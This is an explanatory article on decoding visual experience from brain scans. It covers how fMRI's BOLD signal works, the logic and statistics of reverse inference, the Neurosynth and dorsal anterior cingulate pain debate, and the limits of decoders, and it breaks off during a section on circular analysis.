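# Inferring visual experience from brain scans, and the problem of reverse inference

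## What a brain scan measures and what visual experience means

Inferring visual experience from brain scans means using measurements of a person's brain to work out what that person sees, imagines or dreams. Most of the work uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a technique from the early 1990s that tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. Researchers have used it to identify which of several pictures a volunteer was looking at, reconstruct those pictures, and guess the content of dreams. A few have asked the harder question of whether two people who look at the same thing experience it the same way.

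All of this relies on inferring a state of mind from brain activity. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, and critics have attacked it since the 2000s. Judging it takes some knowledge of what the scanner records and what the word "experience" covers.

### From a picture to a number

Suppose a red square appears on a screen in front of a volunteer in a scanner. Light from the square reaches the retina, which sends signals through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the cortex at the back of the head. The first areas of cortex to receive them, starting with V1, are called early visual cortex. Activity then spreads forward to areas that respond to more complicated things, such as objects and faces, and those areas send signals back. Neurons fire on a scale of milliseconds, and activity takes a fraction of a second to spread through all these areas.

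The scanner detects a change in the blood that follows the firing, not the firing itself. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how one leads to the other. Active neurons release the chemical messenger glutamate at their synapses, the junctions between cells. Neighbouring support cells called astrocytes take up the glutamate, which triggers the release of substances, including nitric oxide, that widen the small arteries nearby. Blood flow to the spot rises by 30 to 50 percent, while oxygen use rises by only 10 to 15 percent. Active tissue therefore ends up with more oxygen in its blood than before, and the method depends on this oversupply.

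Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, disturbs the scanner's magnetic field once it has released its oxygen, which makes the signal from that bit of tissue fade faster. When fresh blood replaces this haemoglobin, the signal lasts longer and that part of the image gets brighter, typically by 0.6 to 0.8 percent of the baseline. This is the blood oxygenation level-dependent (BOLD) signal, which Seiji Ogawa and colleagues first described in animals in 1990.

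The BOLD signal also lags behind neural activity. Koc and colleagues put its main rise within about two seconds of the activity and its peak at four to six seconds. It returns to baseline after 12 to 20 seconds and can then dip below baseline for even longer. *The temporal specificity of BOLD fMRI* cites experiments in which the signal kept pace with stimuli repeating every 1.33 seconds, much faster than the limit of about one every seven seconds that early models implied. The responses to two glimpses a quarter of a second apart will still merge into one.

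The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and returns one value for each, usually every two or three seconds. A typical voxel measures two to four millimetres along each side, though the strongest magnets allow voxels smaller than one millimetre. *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success* gives a density of roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of cortex, while the figures in *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* imply about 16,000. A voxel three millimetres on a side, if it lay wholly in cortex, would therefore hold between about 400,000 and 1.4 million neurons, all represented by one value. Neurons that respond most to red and neurons that respond most to green can sit side by side in the same voxel, and the blood supplies both.

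There is one more complication. BOLD follows local field potentials, the slow electrical fluctuations produced mostly by signals arriving at neurons, better than it follows the spikes that neurons send out. Koc and colleagues cite experiments in which spiking fell and the BOLD signal stayed where it was. A bright voxel in V1 may therefore reflect input from the eyes, or feedback from areas further on, or local traffic that never leaves V1, and the number is the same in each case. (How far anyone should trust the signal is a dispute of its own.)

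### Other ways of recording the brain

Before fMRI, the usual method was positron emission tomography (PET), in which the experimenter injects a radioactive tracer and detectors around the head register where it collects. PET can also map blood flow, but it is slower than fMRI and exposes the volunteer to radiation in every scan. *Advances in High-Field BOLD fMRI* describes how fMRI, which is non-invasive, took over.

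Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the faint magnetic fields outside the head. Both track activity by the millisecond, so they are far better than fMRI at showing when something happened, but they are worse at showing where. Different arrangements of active cortex can produce an identical pattern at the scalp, so even a perfect recording cannot show which arrangement produced it. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, call this the inverse problem, and add that both methods are poor at detecting activity in structures below the cortex.

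Electrodes inside the skull avoid most of these difficulties. They record electrical activity directly, from a few millimetres of tissue or, with the finest wires, from single neurons. Their signal-to-noise ratio is 10 to 100 times that of scalp EEG. However, almost all such recordings in people come from patients with epilepsy that drugs do not control, and surgeons place the electrodes where they suspect the seizures begin. Stockart and colleagues note that this often leaves few electrodes in the occipital lobe, the region at the back of the head that contains V1.

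### Subtraction and decoding

The oldest way to analyse an fMRI scan is to subtract one condition from another. An experimenter shows red squares for thirty seconds, then a blank screen for thirty seconds, and repeats the cycle. In a voxel that responds to the squares, the signal climbs to a plateau and sinks back during the blank. The analyst works out in advance what that curve should look like, by combining the timetable with the standard shape of the blood response, and then measures how much of the curve each voxel's data contain. In the usual notation,

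Y = Xβ + ε

where Y is one voxel's signal over time, X holds the expected curves (one for each condition, plus nuisances such as head movement), β is the set of weights that gives the best fit, and ε is whatever the fit leaves over. Subtraction is a comparison of two of the weights, red minus blank, carried out separately in every voxel. The coloured blobs on published brain images usually mark voxels where such a difference is large compared with the noise. The rest of the brain was busy as well.

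The result depends on which condition the experimenter subtracts. Subtracting the response to a blank screen from the response to a red square leaves everything the square sets off, including responses to its edges, its brightness and its onset. Subtracting the response to a green square of the same size and brightness comes closer to isolating colour. In both cases, the experimenter reasons from a known condition to the brain activity that accompanies it, which is called forward inference.

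Decoding goes the other way, predicting the condition from the pattern across many voxels. A made-up example with two voxels and two colours shows how. The numbers are percentage changes in the BOLD signal on six trials.

| Colour shown | Voxel A | Voxel B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Red | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Red | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| Green | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Green | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
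| Green | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

A subtraction that averages the two voxels shows no difference, because the averages for red and green are identical. Voxel A alone helps only a little. It gave 0.4 on one red trial and 0.5 on one green trial, so a reading in that range could mean either color. Both voxels rise and fall together from trial to trial, perhaps because the volunteer's alertness or breathing changes, and these swings hide the difference between red and green. Subtracting B from A cancels the swings, and the result is positive on every red trial and negative on every green trial.

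A real decoder does this with hundreds or thousands of voxels. As *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* explains, the computer receives labeled examples, called the training set, and finds the voxel weights that best separate the classes. In the toy case, the weights are +1 for A and −1 for B. The experimenter then tests the decoder on trials not used in training, called the test set, because a decoder with thousands of voxels and a few dozen examples can always find some combination of weights that fits the examples perfectly, noise included. If a new trial gives 0.7 in A and 0.5 in B, the decoder outputs "red", and the experimenter checks that against the record.

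A decoder's score must be compared with chance, the score expected from guessing. Chance is 50 percent with two equally frequent colours and 10 percent with ten. If seven trials in ten are red, a decoder that ignores the scan and always answers "red" scores 70 percent. The number of trials also matters. Guessing between two colours by coin flip gets at least eight out of ten right about one time in 18, but at least 16 out of 20 only about one time in 170, though both scores are 80 percent.

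The labels deserve as much attention as the score because they determine what the decoder predicts. In the example, the labels recorded which colour was on the screen, so the answer "red" means that the new pattern resembles those produced when a red square was shown. If an experimenter instead asked the volunteer on each trial which colour they saw, and trained the decoder on those answers, the arithmetic would be the same but the decoder would predict the volunteer's report.

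### Experience, and how anyone finds out about it

A scan of visual experience would have to capture what philosophers call qualia. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Qualia*, Michael Tye asks the reader to imagine staring at a bright turquoise patch in a paint shop, and then at a dull brown one. What it is like to see the first differs from what it is like to see the second, and qualia, in the broad sense, are these felt qualities. Some philosophers use the word more narrowly, for properties that are non-physical, or that nobody can put into words, or about which the person having them cannot be wrong. Many who say they reject qualia reject only qualia in one of these narrower senses. The broad sense is the useful one for brain scans, since a person can accept that turquoise looks some way to them and leave open what that consists in.

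Scientists have no instrument that measures qualia directly. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024) write in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* that any observer can measure behaviour and brain activity, but only the person having an experience can observe it. Researchers instead collect reports, which Stockart and colleagues define as any explicit behaviour that communicates a person's subjective state, such as a sentence, a button press for "seen" or "not seen", or a rating of clarity on a four-point scale. Reports have known faults. Two people with the same faint glimpse may press different buttons because one is more cautious, and a dreamer reports nothing until woken.

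The dreamer shows that a person can have an experience without being able to report it. Ned Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, or what it is like to be in a state, from access consciousness. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for use in reasoning and in controlling action and speech. Block's example is a speaker so absorbed in conversation that they notice only at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's account, the speaker was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but access-conscious of it only from noon. For the opposite case, Block had to invent a patient who is blind in part of the visual field but has correct thoughts about what is there simply pop into mind, with no experience of seeing it. Block did not claim that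 such patients exist.

The speaker in the drill story may have heard nothing before noon and filled in the past afterwards. Asking the speaker cannot settle this, because people cannot report an experience at the time unless they have access to it. This is one reason a brain scan looks so attractive as a second source of evidence, and also why that evidence is so hard to check.

### Picture, processing, experience

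Researchers who study how experience relates to the brain usually look for a neural correlate of consciousness. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, give the standard definition: the minimal neural mechanisms that are jointly sufficient for one particular conscious percept, thought or memory while background conditions, such as a beating heart and a working brainstem, stay constant. Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, explains why the definition requires the mechanisms to be minimal but not necessary. Without "minimal", the entire brain would count as the correlate of every experience. Requiring necessity would be too strict, because two different systems might each be enough to produce pain.

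Chalmers also points out why such a correlate is hard to find. In everyday seeing, the contents of V1 match the contents of experience, and so do those of every later visual area, and even the retina matches to some extent, because each stage feeds the next. A scan of someone calmly looking at a red square cannot separate them. A decoder that gets the colour right may be tracking any of three things:

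- the stimulus, meaning the picture on the screen;
- the brain's processing of it, which can go on without any experience;
- the experience, meaning how the picture looks to the person.

An experimenter can tell these apart only in cases where they differ. Chalmers cites one from Moshe Gur and Max Snodderly. When two equally bright colours alternate fast enough, people see a single fused colour, but the responses of colour-sensitive cells in V1 still alternate with the colours. A decoder using electrodes in those cells could track the alternation perfectly. Its output would match the screen and the activity in V1, but not what the person saw. Chalmers calls the evidence from cases like this suggestive but not entirely conclusive. Dreams are the opposite case, because people have visual experiences without a picture in front of them.

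Processing includes more than it seems to, because it happens both before and after an experience. Suppose a faint square appears on every trial and the volunteer sees it on half of them. Subtracting activity on unseen trials from activity on seen trials removes the effect of the stimulus, since the square never changed. As Stockart and colleagues stress, the remaining activity still mixes the correlate of seeing with its prerequisites, such as a moment of better attention just before the square appeared, and its consequences, such as preparing to press the "seen" button. An area that is more active in that comparison might be where the seeing happens, but it might equally be involved in the attention that made seeing possible or in preparing the button press.

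## Reverse inference: reasoning from brain activity to mental state

Researchers who find extra activity in a brain area usually explain it by looking up what earlier studies found there. If the area was active when earlier volunteers paid attention, the researchers presume that the new volunteers were paying attention too. If it was active when earlier volunteers looked at faces, they presume that the new ones were seeing or imagining a face. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, the psychologist Russell Poldrack (2006) described an "epidemic" of this reasoning and counted his own papers among the cases.

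Newspapers have published reverse inferences too. In 2007 *The New York Times* ran an article about voters who looked at pictures of politicians in a scanner. It claimed that voters who disliked John Edwards felt disgust when they saw him, because their scans showed activity in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Poldrack's slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, reproduce the passage. In 2011 the same newspaper printed a claim that people love their iPhones, this time treating insula activity as a sign of "love and compassion". Yarkoni's *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging* quotes Poldrack's reply that the front part of the insula is active in nearly a third of all imaging studies. Activity that common does very little to distinguish disgust from love, or either of them from whatever else the volunteers were doing.

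### Why the argument is invalid

Poldrack sets the reasoning out in three steps. For an area that responds to faces, they would run like this:

1. In this experiment, area Z was active.
2. In other experiments, area Z was active when people saw faces.
3. Therefore the people in this experiment saw a face.

The conclusion can be false when both premises are true. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Rain makes the grass wet, but wet grass does not prove that it rained, because somebody may have left the sprinkler on. Likewise, step 2 does not rule out other causes of activity in area Z. The argument would be valid if area Z were active only when a person saw a face, but brain areas are rarely so selective. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf writes in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* that many regions, perhaps most, take part in several different mental processes.

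Plenty of good reasoning is invalid in this sense. A doctor who sees a fever and white spots on the tonsils diagnoses strep throat, and is usually right. Calzavarini and Cevolani use this example in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* to explain abduction, the philosopher Charles Peirce's name for reasoning from a fact back to something that would explain it. The diagnosis is good if few other illnesses cause those symptoms and if strep throat is reasonably common among the doctor's patients. A reverse inference must meet the same two conditions, which Bayes' rule expresses as probabilities.

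### Bayes' rule and a face area

Let F mean that the volunteer is seeing a face, and A that the area is active. Then

P(F | A) = P(A | F) P(F) / [ P(A | F) P(F) + P(A | not F) P(not F) ]

The upright bar means "given". P(F) is the prior, the probability before anyone looks at the scan that the volunteer is seeing a face. P(A | F) is how often the area is active when people see a face, which forward inference supplies. P(A | not F) is how often it is active when they see something else. The answer, P(F | A), is the posterior, the probability that the volunteer is seeing a face once the scan shows the area is active.

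Suppose a brain area is active in 90 percent of trials when a person sees a face and in 30 percent when they do not. Suppose also that the prior probability of a face is 0.5. In 200 trials, the area would be active on 90 of the 100 with a face and 30 of the 100 without one. Faces account for 90 of the 120 active trials, so the posterior probability that the person saw a face, given that the area was active, is 0.75.

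Now suppose that only one picture in ten is a face. In 200 trials, the 20 faces produce 18 active trials and the 180 other pictures produce 54. The posterior is 18 out of 72, or 0.25. The area behaved exactly as before, but the same reverse inference went from probably right to probably wrong. A careless reader of the earlier studies would wrongly answer 90 percent in both cases.

The ratio of 90 to 30 reflects the area's selectivity. This ratio, called the Bayes factor, is 3, and it multiplies the prior odds of a face. Even odds become 3 to 1 (a probability of 0.75), and odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9 (0.25). Poldrack quotes a convention that counts a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 as weak evidence, between 3 and 10 as moderate, and above 10 as strong. Someone who starts from a prior of 0.1 and wants to be 95 percent sure of a face needs a Bayes factor of 171. For an area that is active for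 nine faces in ten, that would mean responding to only about one in 190 other things.

Poldrack points out that the prior depends on the experiment. An experimenter who shows only faces can set it close to 1, but then the scan adds almost nothing to what the experimenter already knew. People mostly use reverse inference when they did not control the mental process directly, and in those cases the prior is low. Poldrack advises picking tasks that make the process likely, or looking for independent signs of it in behaviour, such as reaction times.

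### Broca's area in a database

Running this calculation on a real area requires knowing how often the area is active when the process is absent, which no single experiment can show. Poldrack used BrainMap, a database that in September 2005 held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, with each comparison coded by the kind of mental activity involved. Poldrack tested one of the most familiar reverse inferences in the field, inferring language use from activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. The method was to draw a cube 20 millimetres wide around a point in that area and count the comparisons that reported activity inside it.

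| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 19 percent of the language comparisons (166 of 869) and 8.5 percent of the others (199 of 2,353). This gives a Bayes factor of 2.3, which raises a prior probability of 0.5 to 0.69, a weak gain by convention.

The choice of 0.5 makes the inference look stronger than it is, because only 27 percent of the comparisons in BrainMap involved language. Of the 365 comparisons that activated the area, 166 (45 percent) involved language. By these frequencies, someone who saw activity in this part of Broca's area and guessed "language" would be wrong slightly more often than right.

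Reverse inference is also weaker for larger regions, which include more neurons with other functions. When Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 millimetres, the Bayes factor rose to 4.5, and when he enlarged it to 40 millimetres, it fell to 1.7. In a standard brain atlas, the part of the frontal lobe that researchers often equate with Broca's area has the volume of a cube about 28 millimetres wide, so the reverse inferences people actually make are probably near the weak end of this range. Using smaller regions helps, but brains differ in shape, and errors in aligning them limit how small a region can usefully be.

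Poldrack thought the categories were a worse problem. BrainMap sorted cognition into categories such as attention, memory, reasoning and language, and divided language into parts such as speech, syntax and semantics. A reverse inference can only be as specific as the labels it relies on. If "attention" covers several processes that the brain carries out in different ways, counting attention studies will not show that any one of them took place. Poldrack wanted researchers to build a detailed, agreed list of mental processes, like the one geneticists had made for gene functions.

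### Neurosynth and the prior of 0.5

Hand-coding papers is slow, so Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues (2011) replaced it with software called Neurosynth, described in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data*. The program counts the words in the full text of published articles. If "pain" makes up more than one word in a thousand, it classifies the article as a pain study. It then extracts the coordinates of active spots from the article's tables and marks every voxel within 10 millimetres of a spot as active. The first version held 100,953 spots from 3,489 articles.

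For each voxel and each word, the program now has the same four-way table that Poldrack filled in for Broca's area. It tests whether the word and the activity occur together more often than expected by chance, and expresses the result as a z-score, a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no link. It also uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability that an article uses the word, given activity in the voxel.

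Forward and reverse inference gave visibly different brain maps. Areas at the front of the brain were consistently active in studies of pain and of emotion. They were active even more often in studies of other things, so activity there lowered the probability that a study involved pain or emotion. Someone using forward inference from the pain studies alone would have called them pain areas.

Yarkoni and colleagues also tested the method on brain maps from 281 individual volunteers, who had taken part in experiments on working memory (holding something in mind for a few seconds), emotional photographs or painful heat. The program classified each map as one of the three types, so guessing would have been right 33 percent of the time. It correctly identified 94 percent of the memory maps, 70 percent of the emotion maps and 65 percent of the pain maps, without any training on data from those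 people. It could not distinguish articles on "working memory" from articles on "executive" function, two topics that psychologists describe in much the same words.

Neurosynth sets the prior in Bayes' rule at 0.5 for every word. Yarkoni explains why in a blog post, *Still not selective* (2015). About 3.5 percent of the studies in the database used "pain" often enough to count, against 16 percent for "memory". If Neurosynth used those frequencies as priors, common words would come out as the most probable nearly everywhere in the brain, and no pattern of activity would ever point to a rare one. A prior of 0.5 treats all words equally, but the resulting probability for "pain" would be correct only if half of all studies were about pain.

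The choice of prior makes a large difference. On Yarkoni's maps for "pain", the highest probabilities anywhere in the brain are about 20 percent with a prior of 3.5 percent and between 70 and 90 percent with a prior of 50 percent, although the evidence is identical. A Bayes factor of 7 raises a probability of 3.5 percent to 20 percent, and one of 50 percent to 88 percent. A reader who sees "88 percent" beside a brain area without knowing the prior will badly misread it.

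Going back to the database's own frequencies does not fix this, because they reflect what researchers chose to study and managed to publish rather than how often mental states occur. Yarkoni writes that, for all anyone knows, pain could be ten times as common in real life as it is in Neurosynth. The same problem applies to visual experience. People spend hours every day looking at familiar rooms while thinking about something else, and part of every night dreaming, but hardly any published task consists of either.

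The sample of published studies also distorts estimates of how often a mental state activates a brain area, which are supposed to be the reliable part of the calculation. Some states are easier to produce in a scanner than others. A hot plate on the arm reliably hurts, while a sad photograph may have no effect, so pain can look more tightly linked to its brain areas than sadness does. Researchers who expect activity in a certain area are more likely to report it. The software that pools the studies does not distinguish a rise in activity from a fall, or an article about salience from one that uses the word in passing.

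Newer tools learn from whole brain images, which carry more detail than the peak coordinates that Neurosynth copied from tables. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* describes a decoder trained on images shared online. Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, combine maps from many different experiments into one atlas of mental functions. These tools are still limited to the experiments that researchers chose to run.

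### Is the anterior cingulate a pain area?

The best-known test of reverse inference concerned pain and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a strip on the inner surface of each half of the brain that is active in studies on a very wide range of topics. For years, researchers read activity in the anterior cingulate as a sign of mental conflict, such as the pull between two possible answers, until others showed that effort alone also produces it. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, an fMRI study of people's real and ideal selves, recounts this history as part of defending its own reverse inferences.

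Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, argued that the confusion came from reasoning in the wrong direction. Using Neurosynth, which covered 10,903 studies, they first showed that words for pain, executive control, conflict and salience (roughly, how much something stands out) were all associated with activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) in the forward direction. When they ran the calculation in reverse, the three pain words, "pain", "painful" and "noxious", were still associated with activity across most of the dACC, but nearly all the other associations disappeared. At eight points sampled along the dACC, pain passed their significance threshold at seven, conflict at one, and executive control and salience at none. "Pain" had the highest z-score of all the psychological words in Neurosynth at six of the eight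 points. They concluded that pain was the best single account of what the dACC does.

Yarkoni, who had built Neurosynth, publicly disagreed within days. In *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015), he accepted that the back part of the dACC has a fairly strong link with pain, and said that the 2011 Neurosynth paper had already reported it. He disputed the claim that the dACC is selective for pain.

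Lieberman and Eisenberger acknowledged that a posterior of 0.82 based on a prior of 0.5 does not mean an 82 percent chance of pain, so they compared z-scores instead. But a z-score grows with the number of studies as well as with the strength of the link. In Yarkoni's example, a word with a probability of 0.65 from 1,000 studies has a z-score of about 9.5 when tested against 0.5, while a word with a probability of 0.80 from 100 studies has a z-score of only about 6, even though its link is stronger. Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that the number of studies could not be driving their result, because "noxious", with only 85 studies, covered more of the dACC than "motor", with 1,910. That is a fair reply to the charge that pain came out ahead because it had more studies, but a z-score is still not the probability that somebody is in pain.

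Yarkoni then ranked words by strength, and "pain" often did not come first. At one point in the dACC the top word was "experiencing", at 86 percent, followed by "pain" at 82 and "empathic" at 81. At another point "aversive", "anxiety disorders" and "conditioned" led, with "pain" some way behind. Yarkoni wrote that comparing pain with three rivals is like asking people whether they prefer green, fuchsia, orange or yellow and announcing that green is the only colour anyone likes. Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that they had never meant that only pain activates the dACC. Their claim, much smaller than the one in their title, was that pain was a more reliable source of activity there than the rivals they had tested.

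With the database's own frequencies as priors, the probability of pain was 10 percent or less for most dACC points, and the probability of "motor" was far higher. In *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues, including Yarkoni and Poldrack, then checked by hand one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found most selective. They read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity within 8 millimetres of it. Of these studies, 12 percent were about pain, half were about cognition, and a fifth were about social or emotional processes.

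The hand count avoids the problem with counting words, but it still depends on how many pain studies people have published, so by Yarkoni's own argument 12 percent is no more the true figure than 82 percent. Even so, the critics have the stronger case. Twelve percent is around three times the share of pain studies in the database, so activity in that spot is some evidence of pain. But a scientist who saw only that activity in a new volunteer would be wrong to conclude that the volunteer was in pain, a conclusion that would be justified if the area were selective for pain.

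### Defences of reverse inference

After 2006, some researchers began to treat "reverse inference" as simply the name of an error. Several people have argued that this goes too far, most of them starting from the observation that P(A | not F) depends on what "not F" includes.

The psychologist Florian Hutzler argued in 2014 that reverse inference should rely on how an area behaves in the kind of task the volunteers were doing, rather than on its record across the whole of psychology. The invented face area's 30 percent response to everything else could be an average of 60 percent for bodies, 10 percent for houses and various figures for other things. In an experiment that shows only faces and houses, the Bayes factor would then be 9, and a prior of 0.5 would give a posterior of 0.9. In an experiment with faces and bodies, the Bayes factor would be 1.5 and the posterior 0.6. The inference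 can therefore be strong in the right setting, but it doesn't show what activity in the area means in general. Dreams provide no such restricted setting, because a dreamer might be seeing anything.

The philosopher Edouard Machery reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, also in 2014. In his view, a reverse inference needs the activity to discriminate only between two particular hypotheses, so the area's selectivity over all possible ones does not matter. This is a reasonable account of how scientists work, since they usually test one hypothesis against another. But such an inference only ranks the two hypotheses. Activity that favours faces over houses by 9 to 1 would also occur if the volunteer were looking at something else that excites the area as much as faces do.

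Del Pinal and Nathan (2013), in *There and Up Again*, apply reverse inference to a puzzle about moral judgment. Most people say that it is right to flip a switch that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Most also say that it is wrong to push a large person off a footbridge to stop the trolley, though the number of deaths would be the same. One explanation is that people apply an abstract rule against using a person as a means. Another is that the thought of pushing someone triggers a negative emotion that overrides the comparison of deaths. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people as they considered such cases. Cases like the footbridge produced more activity in areas linked with emotion, including the amygdala, while cases like the switch produced more in areas linked with working memory and control. Del Pinal and Nathan take this to support the emotional explanation.

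Del Pinal and Nathan concede that brain imaging seldom confirms a psychological theory or makes it more precise. Researchers can use it to choose between two explanations only if they have a bridge law, a principle that ties a mental process to a pattern of brain activity, and bridge laws come from the same forward studies that Poldrack worried about. Yarkoni and colleagues note that the amygdala also responds in non-emotional states. Del Pinal and Nathan therefore also rely on other evidence. People in an artificially good mood were more willing to push, and so were patients whose brain damage had blunted their emotions but left their reasoning intact. These findings probably support the emotional explanation more strongly than the scans do.

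In 2016, Clark Glymour and Catherine Hanson defended reverse inference by accepting the objection that single brain areas have too many functions and proposing to infer from networks instead, meaning several areas and the influence they have on one another. Poldrack had suggested something similar ten years before. The defence depends on networks being more selective than single areas. They may be, but a network can also have several functions, and researchers have to measure how many.

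Finally, Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish two uses of reverse inference that get mixed up. The weak form suggests a hypothesis worth testing, while the strong form gives a reason to accept one. Much of the disagreement fades if a researcher who notices unexpected activity in a face area treats imagined faces as a possible explanation and then designs an experiment to test it. But researchers often skip the experiment and state the hypothesis as fact in the abstract.

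### Does decoding solve the problem?

Decoding seems to solve the problem of reverse inference, because the experimenter does not have to rely on what an area did in other people's studies. The decoder learns which patterns go with which condition from the same volunteers in the same scanner, and its success on new trials measures how reliable the inference is. By 2011 Poldrack was recommending tools that formally test how well brain data predict mental states, and *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* (Varoquaux and Thirion, 2014) presents decoding as a step towards principled reverse inference. In later papers Del Pinal and Nathan went further, proposing a "pattern-based" reverse inference that needs no assumptions about which area does what.

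Weiskopf's reply distinguishes two kinds of reverse inference. A *predictive* reverse inference treats a pattern of activity as a sign that a mental process is occurring, much as a blood test result can be a sign of diabetes. A *functional* reverse inference adds that the pattern is a sign because that activity carries out the process. Suppose that people move their eyes in a characteristic way when they look at a face. A decoder could then identify face trials from activity in the areas that control eye movements. The decoder would predict well, but it would be wrong to infer that those areas carry out face perception.

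Weiskopf's *What Decoding Can't Do* argues that decoders are good at prediction, and that people keep drawing conclusions about brain function from them. One reason for caution is that decoders are so sensitive that they will use any difference between conditions, whether or not it relates to the process under study. The paper mentions an experiment in which researchers could decode reinforcement, the brain's response to winning or losing, from 30 percent of all voxels, though it is implausible that so much of the brain exists to process rewards.

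The weights inside a decoder can mislead in the same way. Suppose that, of the two voxels whose signals rose and fell together with the volunteer's breathing or alertness, voxel A also carries some information about colour and voxel B carries none. Subtracting B from A removes the shared fluctuations and leaves the colour signal. The decoder therefore gives B a large weight, and a brain map of the weights shows a bright spot where there is no colour information. Stefan Haufe and colleagues worked out a case in which the uninformative voxel gets twice the weight of the useful one. Other researchers object that this happens only when the signal is weak compared with the noise, but in fMRI nobody usually knows how weak it is. Decoding can also miss information that is present. Single neurons in monkeys carry information about whose face the animal is looking at, but pattern decoding of fMRI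 from the same region does not detect it, perhaps because neurons with similar preferences do not cluster together.

The weights are also unstable. Experimenters must choose a decoder's settings, and the settings that give the best predictions tend not to give the same weights twice. In one study that Weiskopf reports, accuracy was about 72 percent when the weight maps from repeated runs had nothing in common, but only 50 percent when the maps agreed moderately well (a correlation of 0.5). In another comparison, the best decoders agreed on the five most important regions, though not on their order, and used anywhere from 10 to 106 regions in total. An experimenter who wants to name the regions responsible has to either give up some accuracy or name regions that may change on the next run.

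Decoding also doesn't show what causes an experience. The same kind of program reads handwritten postcodes, where the ink results from the digit the writer had in mind. A decoder likewise reasons from effect to cause when it infers from brain activity which picture was on the screen, but it uses the same arithmetic to predict what a volunteer will do next. Its output doesn't distinguish activity that produces an experience from activity that merely precedes, accompanies or follows it.

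Decoders also face the problem that one brain area can serve several functions. André Knops and colleagues trained a decoder on activity in the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, while people moved their eyes left or right. They then ran it on people doing sums, to see whether it would label addition "right" and subtraction "left". It did so 55 percent of the time overall, with 61 percent for addition and 49 percent for subtraction, the latter no better than chance. If the result holds up, the same pattern can accompany either a glance to the right or some part of adding two numbers, and the decoder cannot distinguish between them.

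There are opposing arguments, and Weiskopf accepts some of them. For many purposes, a reliable sign is enough. A patient who controls a computer through a brain implant does not need the model's weights to make biological sense. Kragel and colleagues (2018) argue that a map describes what each part of the brain encodes, while a model specifies how the activity of many parts together predicts mind and behaviour, so it is not a failing in a model that its individual weights are hard to interpret. In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues built a model of this kind that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with a sensitivity and specificity of 93 percent. That gives a Bayes factor of about 13, higher than any Neurosynth gave for the dACC.

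That factor of 13 comes from a comparison with warmth. The 7 percent of false alarms came from people with a warm plate on the arm, and the figure might be quite different for people who were frightened or trying hard to remember something. Lieberman and Eisenberger made this point against decoders in the pain paper, arguing that a study that separates pain from no pain cannot show whether the area serves pain better than it serves working memory. A decoder measures P(A | not F) properly, but only for the version of "not F" in its training set. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* reported that there was little evidence that the patterns such decoders learn carry over to new laboratories, experimental designs or groups of people.

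Weiskopf proposes using decoding to find brain regions worth investigating. If many decoders with different settings pick out the same region, and activity there also tracks what people do, then the region is a sensible target for experiments on how it works. This approach suits researchers who want to explain seeing. A reliable predictive inference would be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a sleeping volunteer is seeing a face. But if a decoder was trained on awake people looking at photographs, its hit rate and false alarm rate apply to those people and photographs. To find out whether the rates are the same in sleep, the experimenter has to wake sleepers and ask what they were seeing.

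## How reliable the signal and the statistics are

A reverse inference starts from a statement such as "area Z was active". If that statement is false, the area's selectivity hardly matters. The analysis may have turned noise into a result, or the blood signal may have changed differently from the neural activity. Most studies that test for these problems come from outside vision research, but vision researchers use the same scanners and much of the same software.

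### Circular analysis

Suppose a researcher scans 16 people while they look at pictures and gives each of them a questionnaire about how vivid their visual experience is. For each of 10,000 voxels, the researcher calculates the correlation between activity and questionnaire score across the 16 people. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

Suppose that the scans contain nothing but noise. With only 16 people, correlations between voxel activity and the scores scatter widely around zero, and about one in 400 is larger than 0.7 in size by chance. That makes about 25 in 10,000 voxels. If the researcher keeps those voxels and averages the size of their correlations, the average is 0.74. If the researcher instead averages the activity of the dozen or so kept voxels with positive correlations, and correlates that average with the scores, the correlation is about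 0.97. It is higher because averaging cancels the noise that differs between voxels but keeps their shared chance resemblance to the scores. A graph would show 16 points close to a straight line. In 16 new people, the correlation in the same voxels would probably be close to zero.

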